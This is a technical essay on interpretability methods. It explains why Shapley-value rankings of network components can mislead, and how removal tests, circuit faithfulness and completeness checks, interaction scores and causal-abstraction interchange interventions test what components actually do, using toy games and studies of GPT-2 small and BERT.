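Behaviour in partly ablated networks may be weak evidence of how the intact network behaves. Spoofing, in which replaced outputs give later components misleading inputs, can build up as the experimenter replaces more outputs. A head might therefore score high because it partly repairs a state that only ablation can produce.

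A backup component can also get a high Shapley score. Suppose a network has ten components. One of them, the backup, can produce the answer alone, and any five of the other nine can produce it together. The metric is 1 when the network gives the answer and 0 otherwise. The backup adds 1 when fewer than five of the others are intact and nothing otherwise, so its score is 1/2. The other nine split the remaining 1/2, about 0.056 each. The backup has by far the highest score, even though removing it from the full network doesn't change the metric.

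Knowing that the backup exists may still be useful, but its score doesn't describe how the model normally runs. Researchers can avoid confusing the two by reporting a component's average contribution at each coalition size. The Shapley value is the average of these $n$ numbers, and researchers who sample random orders already have the data to compute them. In this example, the average contribution would be 1 at each of the five smallest sizes and 0 at each of the five largest.

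### Sampling error

When researchers estimate a Shapley value from random orders, as they must for Mixtral's 256 experts, the estimate has a sampling error. With $m$ independent orders, the standard error is $s/\sqrt{m}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the component's marginal contributions, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

Estimating a Shapley value by sampling takes a lot of compute when a component matters in only a few orders. If it adds 1 to the metric in 1% of orders and nothing in the rest, its Shapley value is 0.01. After 100 sampled orders, the standard error is also about 0.01, and reducing it to 0.001 takes about 9,900 orders. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* shows the same pattern in practice, with estimates that are unstable for small samples and stabilize as the samples grow. When a researcher ranks thousands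 of components, some are likely to reach the top partly because of sampling error.

Random replacement values add another source of error, because they make each entry in the coalition table an estimate. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* gives a bound on how many draws are enough. For a loss between 0 and 1, about 2,125 draws per coalition guarantee, with 95% probability, that all 1,024 entries for ten heads are within 0.05 of their true values. This is a worst-case figure, and fewer draws are often enough. The paper also uses the same draws for neighbouring coalitions, so that some of the noise cancels when their values are subtracted.

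### Variation across prompts and methods

Sampling more orders does not help if the result depends on the choice of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this dependence for the edges between components. They measured how much the metric changed when an edge took its value from a corrupted prompt while the rest of the network ran normally. This measure is closer to a removal drop than to a Shapley value.

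In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often close to half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. That isn't a serious problem for the average itself, but it can be when researchers use the averages to select a circuit, because small changes can push an edge above or below the cut-off.

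To test this, Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement and repeated the whole circuit search each time. They used gradient-based methods on three language models and three tasks. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of their combined edges. The overlap was higher when they used new datasets of the same kind (about 79%) or paraphrased the prompts (about 80%).

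The choice of method could matter even more. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to complete a year with a later one, changing both the replacement value and the way scores were combined across prompts produced a circuit that shared less than 9% of the combined edges with the original. Yet each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. The overlap could not have exceeded 36%, because the circuits had 10 and 28 edges, but 9% is still very low.

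The study did not measure Shapley values, so a Shapley ranking could be more or less stable than these figures suggest. But a Shapley ranking also averages scores over a finite set of prompts and then selects the top components, so it can have the same problem. Because Shapley values are additive, a researcher who saves each component's scores on individual prompts can resample them and check whether the same components stay at the top, without running the network again. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 80% across at least 100 resamples.

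### What to report

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know how the researchers built the coalition table. A report should therefore state:

- which model's output the metric measures, in what units, and whether the comparison is with the correct answer or with the intact model;
- how many prompts the researchers used, where they came from, how common each answer was, and how much the scores varied between prompts;
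- what replaced an ablated component's output, including the data behind any mean and the source of any other prompt;
- which components could be ablated, how the researchers divided them up, and what state the rest of the network was in;
- how many orders they sampled, the standard errors, and the average contributions at different coalition sizes.

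## Testing whether a high-scoring component is necessary or sufficient

Suppose a Shapley ranking has passed all the checks so far. The metric is the network's own output, the sampling error is small, and one attention head is clearly at the top. The head's high Shapley value does not establish that the network needs it (necessity) or that it can do the task by itself (sufficiency). Both claims are easy to test.

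### Removal drop and solo gain

The removal drop measures what the network loses without component $i$, and the solo gain measures what $i$ achieves by itself:

$$\text{drop}_i = v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}),\qquad \text{gain}_i = v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)$$

The component is necessary if the removal drop is close to the whole metric, and sufficient if the solo gain is close to the whole metric.

Each test has a weight of $1/n$ in the Shapley average, because the subset formula gives both the empty coalition and the coalition of all the other components a weight of $0!\,(n-1)!/n!=1/n$. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so each test of a head has a weight of 1/144. The other 98.6% of the weight is on networks in which some of the other heads are intact and some are not.

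Testing all 144 heads for both necessity and sufficiency requires evaluating 290 versions of the network: the intact network, the fully ablated network, 144 with one head missing and 144 with only one head left. Sampling two restoration orders takes 288 evaluations, so a researcher who has already sampled hundreds of orders can add both tests with very little extra computation.

The performance drop from removing a component depends on what replaces its output, just as a Shapley value does. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that does the least damage on average, and prove that no other replacement chosen independently of the current input does less. For the median component of GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did only 18% as much damage as inserting the component's output from another random prompt. A drop that stays large under optimal ablation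 is therefore good evidence that the component is necessary. If the drop appears only with cruder replacements, it may come mostly from passing incorrect information to later components.

### Equal scores, different answers

A component's Shapley value reveals little about whether the component is necessary or sufficient, as three small games with two components show. Each component receives half the total Shapley value in all three games, but the network needs both components in the AND game, either one is enough in the OR game, and each adds half the output in the sum game.

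| Components left intact | AND | OR | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Removal drop of each | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Solo gain of each | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

With two components, a component's Shapley score determines the sum of its removal drop and its solo gain, but not the size of each. A component with a score of 1/2 could therefore be necessary but useless alone, or sufficient but dispensable.

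A component can have a positive Shapley value and be neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose a network with three components answers correctly when at least two are intact and fails otherwise, and we score a correct answer as 1 and a failure as 0. If we add the components one at a time, each raises the score by 1 when it is added second and by 0 when it is added first or third, so its Shapley value, the average over all orders, is 1/3. But removing any one component from the full network doesn't lower the score, because the other two are enough, and any one component alone scores 0.

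The score in such a case need not be small. Imagine 144 heads, one of which produces the answer together with any other head. Without it, the other 143 can produce the answer, but only if they are all intact. The special head adds 1 in every position except the first and the last, so its Shapley value is 142/144, or about 0.99 out of a total of 1. Yet the intact network loses nothing when the experimenter removes it, and the head can do nothing alone. (With three components instead of 144, this is the majority game again.)

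Shapley scores don't generally determine a component's solo gain or removal drop, because they compress the table of coalition values. If we set the value of the empty coalition to zero, a table for $n$ components has $2^n-1$ other entries, which a Shapley ranking reduces to $n$ scores. For ten components, 1,023 entries become ten scores, and for 144, about $2\times10^{43}$ become 144. With two components, three entries become two scores. Suppose A alone and B alone each have value $t$ and the pair has value 1. Both scores are then $\tfrac12[t+(1-t)]=\tfrac12$ for any $t$, while the solo gain is $t$ and the removal drop is $1-t$. The AND, sum and OR games are the cases $t=0$, $t=\tfrac12$ and $t=1$.

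The lost information includes exactly what would separate necessity from sufficiency. Starting from any table $v$ whose empty coalition has value zero, we can write a second table in which each coalition earns what the first network loses when those components are ablated:

$$v^*(S)=v(N)-v(N\setminus S)$$

When a component joins $S$ in the second table, it adds the same amount as it would in the first table by joining the other components outside $S$. The second table therefore has the same marginal contributions, but the ones that came early in an order now come late. Since the Shapley value weights all orders equally, every score stays the same. However, each component's removal drop and solo gain swap, as they do between AND and OR. When these two quantities differ, even exact Shapley values can't determine which is which.

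### Choosing a group from the top of the ranking

Researchers often use a ranking to pick a group of components and propose it as a circuit. The scores can mislead here too. For example, a network might have six components. Keeping either p or q intact adds 3 to the metric, and keeping both adds no more than that. The other four, a, b, c and d, add 1 together, but only if all four are intact. The intact network scores 4.

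Additivity lets us score the two parts separately. Symmetry splits the 3 points equally between p and q, and the remaining point equally among the other four.

| Component | Shapley value | Removal drop | Solo gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p, q | 1.5 each | 0 | 3 |
| a, b, c, d | 0.25 each | 1 | 0 |

The two components with the highest scores, p and q, are the only ones the network can lose without harm when a single component is removed. Keeping the top five by score leaves out one of a, b, c and d, so the network earns 3 of the 4 points. The best set of five is a, b, c and d with either p or q, which earns all 4.

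Ranking by removal drop instead would fix this case but spoil others, as the next table shows.

| Number of components kept | Highest Shapley values | Largest removal drops | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If we exchange AND and OR, the network needs both p and q for the 3 points, and any one of the other four components earns the last point. The Shapley values stay the same, but the top three components by score now earn all 4 points. A researcher cannot tell the two networks apart from the ranking alone, but can do so by running the network with only those three components intact, which requires a single entry of the coalition table.

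### Noising and denoising

In work on language models, these tests usually go by other names, such as noising and denoising. Researchers take a clean prompt, which the model completes correctly, and a corrupted prompt, which differs in a detail that changes the answer. Noising means running the clean prompt with one component set to its value from the corrupted prompt. Denoising means running the corrupted prompt with one component set to its value from the clean prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the reward models used in training, labels noising a measure of necessity and denoising a measure of sufficiency.

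Noising one component measures its removal drop, with the corrupted value as the replacement. Denoising, however, is a less strict test than a solo gain. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates the difference with an example in which components A and B feed into C, and only C is connected to the output. C computes A AND B in one version and A OR B in the other.

| Test | AND: A or B | AND: C | OR: A or B | OR: C |
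| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noising (removal drop) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Solo gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the AND circuit, noising finds all three components and denoising finds only C. In the OR circuit, the results are swapped. The solo gains follow from the definitions and are all zero, because C alone has no inputs, and the signal from A or B can't reach the output when C is ablated.

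Denoising gives higher numbers for two reasons. The clean value inserted at C already includes the results of what A and B computed on the clean prompt, and a clean value inserted at A can still pass through C, which is running. A successful denoising test therefore supports the claim that a clean value at this component is enough to change the answer when the rest of the network is running. It doesn't show that the component could produce the answer alone, which is rarely possible in a network that computes in several steps.

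The labels "necessary" and "sufficient" are also easy to mix up. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes inserting clean values into a corrupted run as a test of sufficiency in its main text, but as a test of necessity in a figure caption. Checking which prompt the experimenters ran and which values they inserted is safer than relying on the label.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

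Testing a single component cannot show whether a proposed circuit contains the right group of components. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced three tests for whole circuits. They traced indirect object identification in GPT-2 small to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Their metric $F$ is the average logit difference between the correct name and the other name in the sentence, and it was 3.56 for the full model $M$.

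The faithfulness test in *Interpretability in the Wild* measures whether the components of the circuit $C$ are sufficient as a group. It ablates everything outside $C$ and compares $F(C)$ with $F(M)$. Each ablated head's output is replaced with its mean over sentences built from the same template with three unrelated names. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of $F(M) = 3.56$, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

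Faithfulness does not detect missing duplicates. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical subcircuits, either of which is enough. A circuit that includes only one of them passes the faithfulness test, although it leaves out half of what the model uses. They therefore test completeness by ablating the same set of components, $K$, in both the circuit and the full model. The incompleteness score

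$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K$ inside $C$. If $K$ is the subcircuit that the researchers found, what remains of the circuit can do nothing, while the full model still has the duplicate and works normally.

In the six-component game, the more faithful of two five-component circuits is the less complete one. The best five components, say p, a, b, c and d, have a faithfulness gap of zero. But if $K$ contains just p, removing it from both leaves the circuit with a value of 1 and the full network, which still has q, with a value of 4, so the incompleteness score is 3. The top five by Shapley value have a faithfulness gap of 1, and no choice of $K$ gives them an incompleteness score above 1. When a circuit lacks only one component, its incompleteness score for a given $K$ is the size of that component's marginal contribution to $C\setminus K$. The completeness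 test uses the largest of these contributions, whereas the Shapley value averages them.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try all of them. Wang and colleagues chose $K$ in three ways: at random, as a whole class of similar heads, and by a greedy search that picked nodes one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The first two gave small scores. The greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit fails the hardest version of the test, as the researchers acknowledge. These sets usually mixed heads from different classes, and the researchers could not explain them.

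Minimality guards against useless members. For each component $i$ in the circuit, the experimenter looks for a set $K$ of other members such that removing $i$ makes a large difference once $K$ is gone:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{i\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

Every head in the circuit reached at least 1% of the original logit difference for some $K$. This requirement is much weaker than necessity. In the six-component game, p has a removal drop of zero but passes easily if $K$ contains q. A positive Shapley value computed within the circuit guarantees a pass, because the component must add at least that much to some coalition. Of the three tests, minimality is the only one for which a high Shapley value is direct evidence of passing.

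GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three heads they had identified as copying the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads took over, and the researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They also tested a simpler circuit without the backups or the heads that push against the correct answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so a test of faithfulness alone would have favored it. But random and class-by-class ablations showed that it was incomplete, because the model kept working in cases where the simpler circuit did not.

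Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares backup heads to a case from philosophy in which Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's rock would have. Philosophers call this preemption, as distinct from overdetermination, in which both rocks hit at once. The distinction matters for explaining how a model works, but the coalition table does not record it. With a perfect backup, both cases produce the table of the OR game, and each component scores 1/2, even if one is idle whenever the network is intact. According to Mueller, researchers had documented preemption in language models by 2024 but had not shown true overdetermination, because the effects of similar components usually add up at least partly.

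### How stable are the circuit tests?

These tests are more informative than a score, but their results depend on how researchers run them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test on the same 26-head circuit with different methods. Some reasonable choices gave a faithfulness above 100%, and others gave one below 0%, meaning the ablated model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one. Ablating connections outside the circuit, rather than heads, raised the result substantially. Replacing values with those from another prompt, rather than with a mean, lowered it, and so did ablating at every position in the sentence. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used exactly the same method.

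The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 85%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues computed the percentages first, they got substantially higher results, and a few prompts reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while differing from it on many individual prompts.

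Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly determines what the task is. They demonstrate this with tiny transformers compiled from a known program, which establishes the correct circuit. In one of them, a connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Like the constant $g$ in the previous section, it is needed under zero ablation but not when the replacement comes from another input, so the two ablation methods have different correct circuits. Three automatic search methods that used values from other inputs made no mistakes on these models when their answers were compared with the circuit for that kind of ablation. They had seemed to make mistakes because their answers were compared with the circuit for zero ablation.

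A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on the choice of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the faithfulness of indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 on prompts unlike those used to find them. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on such sentences, −0.41 when the sentences contained filler text, and −0.62 when they mentioned a third person. These circuits contained 5% of the model's connections and came from a fast gradient-based search, so the result is weak evidence about circuits that researchers have traced by hand.

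A high faithfulness score also needs a baseline. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that recognises the particle sprays left by top quarks. Six of its 16 heads recovered 97.3% of the full model's AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. But random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, which is at least half of any model's score. Rai and Ganguly also compared their circuit with random groups of six heads. It scored at the 96th percentile, so about one random group in 25 did at least as well. The circuit is better than chance, but these baselines make the 97.3% much less impressive.

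Software now makes it easier to run several checks. Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, which supports zero, mean and other-prompt ablation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, which offers thirteen search methods and reports six diagnostics instead of a single faithfulness score. By Seth and colleagues' count, MIB, a benchmark for comparing search methods, covers two of the six, and AutoCircuit covers two in part. They built CircuitKIT partly because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of search methods. As a simple precaution, a researcher with a Shapley ranking can test the selected group under at least two ablation methods and against random groups of the same size.

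### AND and OR in a real circuit

The small games would matter less if trained networks only added up the effects of their components. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for three kinds of relation among the connections of GPT-2 small: AND, OR and sum (which they called ADDER gates). They ran each circuit search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They labelled connections AND if only noising found them, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did.

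They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the model's output probabilities on indirect object identification. For AND gates, removing two had about the same effect as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The results for single connections partly follow from how the researchers assigned the labels, since they used noising, which is itself a removal test. The comparison between one removal and two depends less on the labeling method, so it is better evidence that the relations are real.

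The labels depend on both searches returning similar numbers of connections. If noising returns many more than denoising, some ADDER connections will be mislabeled as AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the numbers equal. They also found that ADDER gates contributed significantly more to the output than the other two kinds, which fits Mueller's expectation that effects mostly add up.

Their analysis gives a rule for the smallest circuit that passes each test. A faithful circuit needs every connection of each AND and ADDER gate but only one from each OR gate. They call a circuit complete if removing it from the full model breaks the behaviour. This definition is simpler than Wang and colleagues' and tests whether the group of components is necessary. A complete circuit needs every connection of each OR and ADDER gate but only one from each AND gate.

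In the six-component game, the smallest group that earns all 4 points is a, b, c and d with either p or q. The smallest group whose removal leaves nothing is p and q with any one of the other four, which are also the top three by Shapley value. In this network, the ranking is therefore a good guide to which components to remove to break the behaviour, but a poor guide to which to keep. Swapping AND and OR reverses this without changing the scores.

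OR gates may also explain some of the disagreement between repeated circuit searches. A search that needs only one of an OR gate's connections can pick any of them, depending on its search order or random starting point. When Chen and colleagues ran searches with 30 random seeds, the circuits differed less if the search combined noising and denoising. The combined circuits were also more complete, but they were no more faithful than those from noising alone. Chen and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to show a direct advantage over existing methods.

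### Do interaction scores fill the gap?

Someone who likes Shapley values might reply that the problem is having only one number per component. Interaction scores, which measure what components achieve jointly, could supply the rest. This is correct in principle. The most complete version uses Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a single component is its solo gain. The dividend of a pair is what the pair earns beyond its two solo gains, and the dividend of a larger group is what it earns beyond the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it:

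$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

| Game | Single components | Pairs | Larger groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 0 each | 1 | |
| OR | 1 each | −1 | |
| Sum | 1/2 each | 0 | |
| Majority of three | 0 each | 1 each | −2 for all three |
| Six components | 3 each for p and q, 0 for the rest | −3 for p and q, 0 for the rest | 1 for a, b, c and d together, 0 for the rest |

The negative dividend in the OR game cancels a point that the two solo gains would otherwise count twice. Adding up the dividends of all the groups inside a coalition, together with the value of the empty coalition, gives back the coalition's entry in the table. No information is lost, and all three quantities follow from the dividends of the groups that contain $i$:

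$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|},\qquad \text{drop}_i=\sum_{S\ni i}m(S),\qquad \text{gain}_i=m(\{i\})$$

The Shapley value divides each group's dividend equally among its members. A component's removal drop is the sum of the full dividends of every group that contains it, and its solo gain is the dividend of the component alone. In the majority game, each component belongs to two pairs with dividend $1$ and one triple with dividend $-2$, so its Shapley value is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac23=\tfrac13$ and its removal drop is $1+1-2=0$.

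A full set of dividends therefore determines necessity and sufficiency, but only because it is the coalition table in another form. It has as many numbers as the table, and computing them requires every entry. This takes 1,024 measurements for ten heads, which is feasible, but about 2 × 10^43 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Measuring only the removal drops and solo gains of those 144 heads directly takes 290 measurements.

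Pairwise scores are the affordable compromise, since 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs. If no group larger than two has a dividend, they are all that a researcher needs:

$$\text{drop}_i=\phi_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}m(\{i,j\}),\qquad \text{gain}_i=\phi_i-\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}m(\{i,j\})$$

In the example from the first section, where the metric was 0, 2, 0 and 6, head A has a Shapley value of 4 and shares a dividend of 4 with B. The formulas give a removal drop of 6 and a solo gain of 2, which match the differences computed directly from the metric.

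Pairwise scores can completely miss interactions that involve larger groups. In the six-component game, a and b have a pairwise dividend of zero because they contribute nothing unless c and d are also intact. The Shapley interaction index gives a and b a positive score because it averages the interaction between two components over all coalitions of the others. But positive and negative interactions can cancel in that average. In the majority game, two components interact by +1 when the third is absent, because together they produce an answer that neither could produce alone, and by −1 when the third is present, because either of them is then enough. The average is zero. Three components that each simply add 1/3 also have Shapley values of 1/3 and average interactions of zero. The two networks therefore have the same Shapley values and the same average interactions, although removing one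 component lowers the metric by a third in the additive network and doesn't change it in the majority game.

### Taking the minimum instead of the average

*MinShap* takes the smallest of a variable's marginal contributions across orderings, instead of their average as the Shapley value does. The paper's main example is a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences the outcome. All three variables have positive Shapley values (2/6, 5/6 and 11/6). But $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing to the prediction once $X_3$ is known, so each has a minimum of 0. The other two variables cannot replace $X_3$, whose contributions range from 1 to 3, so its minimum is 1.

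If a component's smallest marginal contribution across all coalitions is positive, the component helps every coalition. Removing it from the full network therefore lowers the score by at least that minimum, and adding it to the empty coalition raises the score by at least as much. This holds for any network.

A minimum of zero is much harder to interpret. The paper proves that it indicates redundancy under null monotonicity. Head B violated that condition earlier because it became useful only once A was in place, and AND relations violate it in the same way. In the AND game, each component adds 0 alone and 1 when the other is present, so the minimum is 0 even though the network needs both. The minimum is also 0 in the OR game, where the components are redundant. In the six-component game, all six components have a minimum of 0. Interpreting this as redundancy is correct for p and q but wrong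 for a, b, c and d, because removing any one of those four lowers the network's score by a point.

Where null monotonicity holds, the minimum is zero exactly when the removal drop is zero. *MinShap* was designed mainly for statistics, where researchers must estimate from limited data how much a variable adds to the others, and combining many such estimates can make the result more stable. An experimenter who can ablate a network's components needs this less, because ablating one component and rerunning the prompts measures the removal drop directly.

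## Testing what a component computes

Shapley values, removal drops, solo gains and interaction scores all come from the coalition table, and the two-head example showed that networks can have the same table even when their components have different roles. In that example, the order of the layers was enough to rule out one of the two explanations. In the two pairs of small networks below, the units are in the same layer, so layer order doesn't help and the experimenter needs a different test.

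### Two networks that add four bits

Let a, b, c and d be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two networks each have two hidden units and output the sum of those units' values, which is a + b + c + d. The units hold a + b and c + d in the first network, and a + c and b + d in the second.

Every unit has a mean of 1, so mean ablation sets it to 1. The metric is 1 minus the average squared error. With one unit ablated, the output is off by the difference between that unit's true value and 1. The true value is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, so the average squared error is 1/2. With both units ablated, the output is always 2, and the average squared error is 1.

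| Units left intact | Units hold a + b, c + d | Units hold a + c, b + d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| unit 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| unit 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Each unit's Shapley value, removal drop and solo gain are all 1/2 in both networks.

An interchange intervention distinguishes the networks. The experimenter records unit 1's value on one input, the source, and then runs the network on another input, the base, while holding unit 1 at the recorded value. With 1100 as the source and 0000 as the base, unit 1 in the first network keeps its source value of 1 + 1 = 2 and unit 2 has its base value of 0, so the output is 2. In the second network, unit 1's source value is 1 + 0 = 1, so the output is 1.

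The tables match only because the metric averages over inputs; scoring each input separately would show a difference. On the input 0100, unit 1 of the first network holds 1, which is also its mean, so ablating it changes nothing. Unit 1 therefore scores 0, and unit 2 scores 1. In the second network, the scores are reversed.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) give a similar example for integrated gradients. This attribution method adds up the output's sensitivity to a unit along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Their network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One unit holds 3 + 4 and the other holds 5 + 2, so both receive an attribution of 7 despite adding different numbers. They use the example to argue that a single number per unit cannot express how the network builds up its answer. They don't consider the equal attributions a flaw in integrated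 gradients.

### Two networks with a spare unit

Scoring each input separately doesn't distinguish the two networks in the second pair. In both, the input x is +1 or −1, equally often, and two units each copy it. The first network outputs unit 1's value unless that value is zero, in which case it outputs unit 2's value. The second network does the same with the units swapped. Ablation sets a unit to zero, which is also its mean.

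| Units left intact | Output, unit 1 has priority | Output, unit 2 has priority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| unit 1 | x | x |
| unit 2 | x | x |
| both | x | x |

Each coalition gives the same output in both networks on every input, so any metric computed from these outputs, and any score computed from that metric, is also the same. If the metric is the output multiplied by x, both networks give the OR game from the previous section, where each unit has a Shapley value of 1/2 and a removal drop of zero.

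When each network runs on x = +1 with unit 1 held at −1, its value on the other input, the first network outputs −1 because unit 1 has priority. The second still outputs +1.

The result depends on the type of ablation. If the experimenter replaces a unit's value with its value on another, randomly chosen input, the tables differ. Unit 1 scores 1 and unit 2 scores 0 in the first network, and the scores are reversed in the second. But this kind of ablation is itself an interchange intervention, averaged over many sources. Because of the averaging, it still doesn't distinguish the two networks that add bits, which both get values of −1, 0, 0 and 1.

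### Causal abstraction

Each swap above tested a guess about what a unit holds. The theory of causal abstraction makes such tests precise. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers already have every low-level causal fact about a network, because they can read and change all its weights and activations. They lack a simpler description that is still true of the network.

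The simpler description is an algorithm, written as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. It is an abstraction of the network if a researcher can assign each variable its own group of units, plus a rule for translating the units' values into the variable's value, such that intervening on the units has the same effect as intervening on the variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) expresses this in terms of interchange interventions. For every base input $b$ and source input $s$,

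$$A^{X\leftarrow s}(b)=N^{L\leftarrow s}(b)$$

The left side is the output of the algorithm $A$ on $b$ when its variable $X$ takes the value it would have on $s$. The right side is the output of the network $N$ on $b$ when the units at location $L$ take the values they would have on $s$.

Trained networks rarely meet this condition for every pair of inputs. Researchers therefore report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of tested pairs for which the two outputs agree. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use it to measure how nearly an algorithm is an abstraction of a network. If $D$ is the set of tested pairs, then

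$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(b,s)\text{ in }D\text{ with }A^{X\leftarrow s}(b)=N^{L\leftarrow s}(b)}{|D|}$$

The test has five steps, which we can follow on the networks that add four bits.

1. State the algorithm. Here it is "add a and b to get S, then add c and d to S".
2. Align its variables with components. We align S with unit 1.
3. Predict the result of each swap from the algorithm alone. If a′ and b′ are the source's bits, the output should be a′ + b′ + c + d. For the base 0000 and the source 1100, the prediction is 2.
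4. Swap unit 1 in the network and record the output. The first network gives 2 and the second gives 1.
5. Score the agreement over many pairs. With 16 possible inputs there are 256 pairs. The first network agrees with the algorithm on all of them and the second on 96, or 37.5%.

A unit with no effect on the output would also agree on 96 pairs, so the 37.5% is not evidence that the algorithm is partly right about the second network. In those 96 pairs, S has the same value on the base and the source, so the algorithm predicts no change. Geiger and colleagues address this by focusing on "impactful" pairs, for which the swap changes the algorithm's output. The first network agrees on all 160 of these pairs, the second on 56 (35%), and a unit with no effect would agree on none.

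The researcher predicts the result before making the swap because almost any single result is compatible with some explanation of what the unit does, and someone who sees the result first can choose an explanation to fit it.

### Choosing which swaps to run

A real network has too many pairs to test them all, and some are much more informative than others. Suppose we know that unit 1 adds bit a to one other bit but not which one. With 1100 as the source and 0000 as the base, the output is 2 if the other bit is b and 1 if it is c or d. A better choice is 0100 as the source and 0001 as the base, which separates all three hypotheses in one swap because the output is 2 for b, 1 for c and 0 for d.

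Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this idea into a procedure. It starts with a list of candidate explanations, repeatedly runs an intervention for which some of them predict different results, and removes those whose predictions were wrong. It stops when no permitted intervention could distinguish the remaining candidates. If the true explanation was on the original list, all the remaining candidates give the same predictions as the true one for every permitted intervention, including those not run.

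They tested the procedure on networks that read images of three coloured digits. Ink colour correlated with digit size, so a network could use either shape or colour. Ordinary convolutional networks made no errors on held-out images, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels in 26% of cases. Colour-based labels disagree with shape-based labels equally often, so the networks followed shape no better than a network using only colour would have. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to establish what a network was responding to.

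The guarantee holds only if the true explanation is among the candidates. When a network could bypass a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could finish normally and still give a false guarantee. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these failures. A researcher testing a head's role can use the same check by running some random swaps after the targeted ones, since targeted swaps only distinguish between hypotheses already proposed.

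### A test on a trained language model

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread", had a fixed structure, and a known algorithm could label each pair by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. BERT labelled 88% of new examples correctly, compared with 46% for an LSTM, an older type of network.

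To find out whether BERT also compared the phrases, they searched for a location that might hold the result for each phrase. They then took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and tried every ordered pair of them, one million in all, as base and source.

The scoring was stricter than average accuracy because it used the largest set of examples in which every swap between any two members succeeded in both directions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network on that set, though perhaps not elsewhere. For almost every phrase, BERT had a set of significant size, while the LSTM's sets were much smaller. For instance, the result of comparing the two object phrases best matched a location in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of an adjective in the first sentence.

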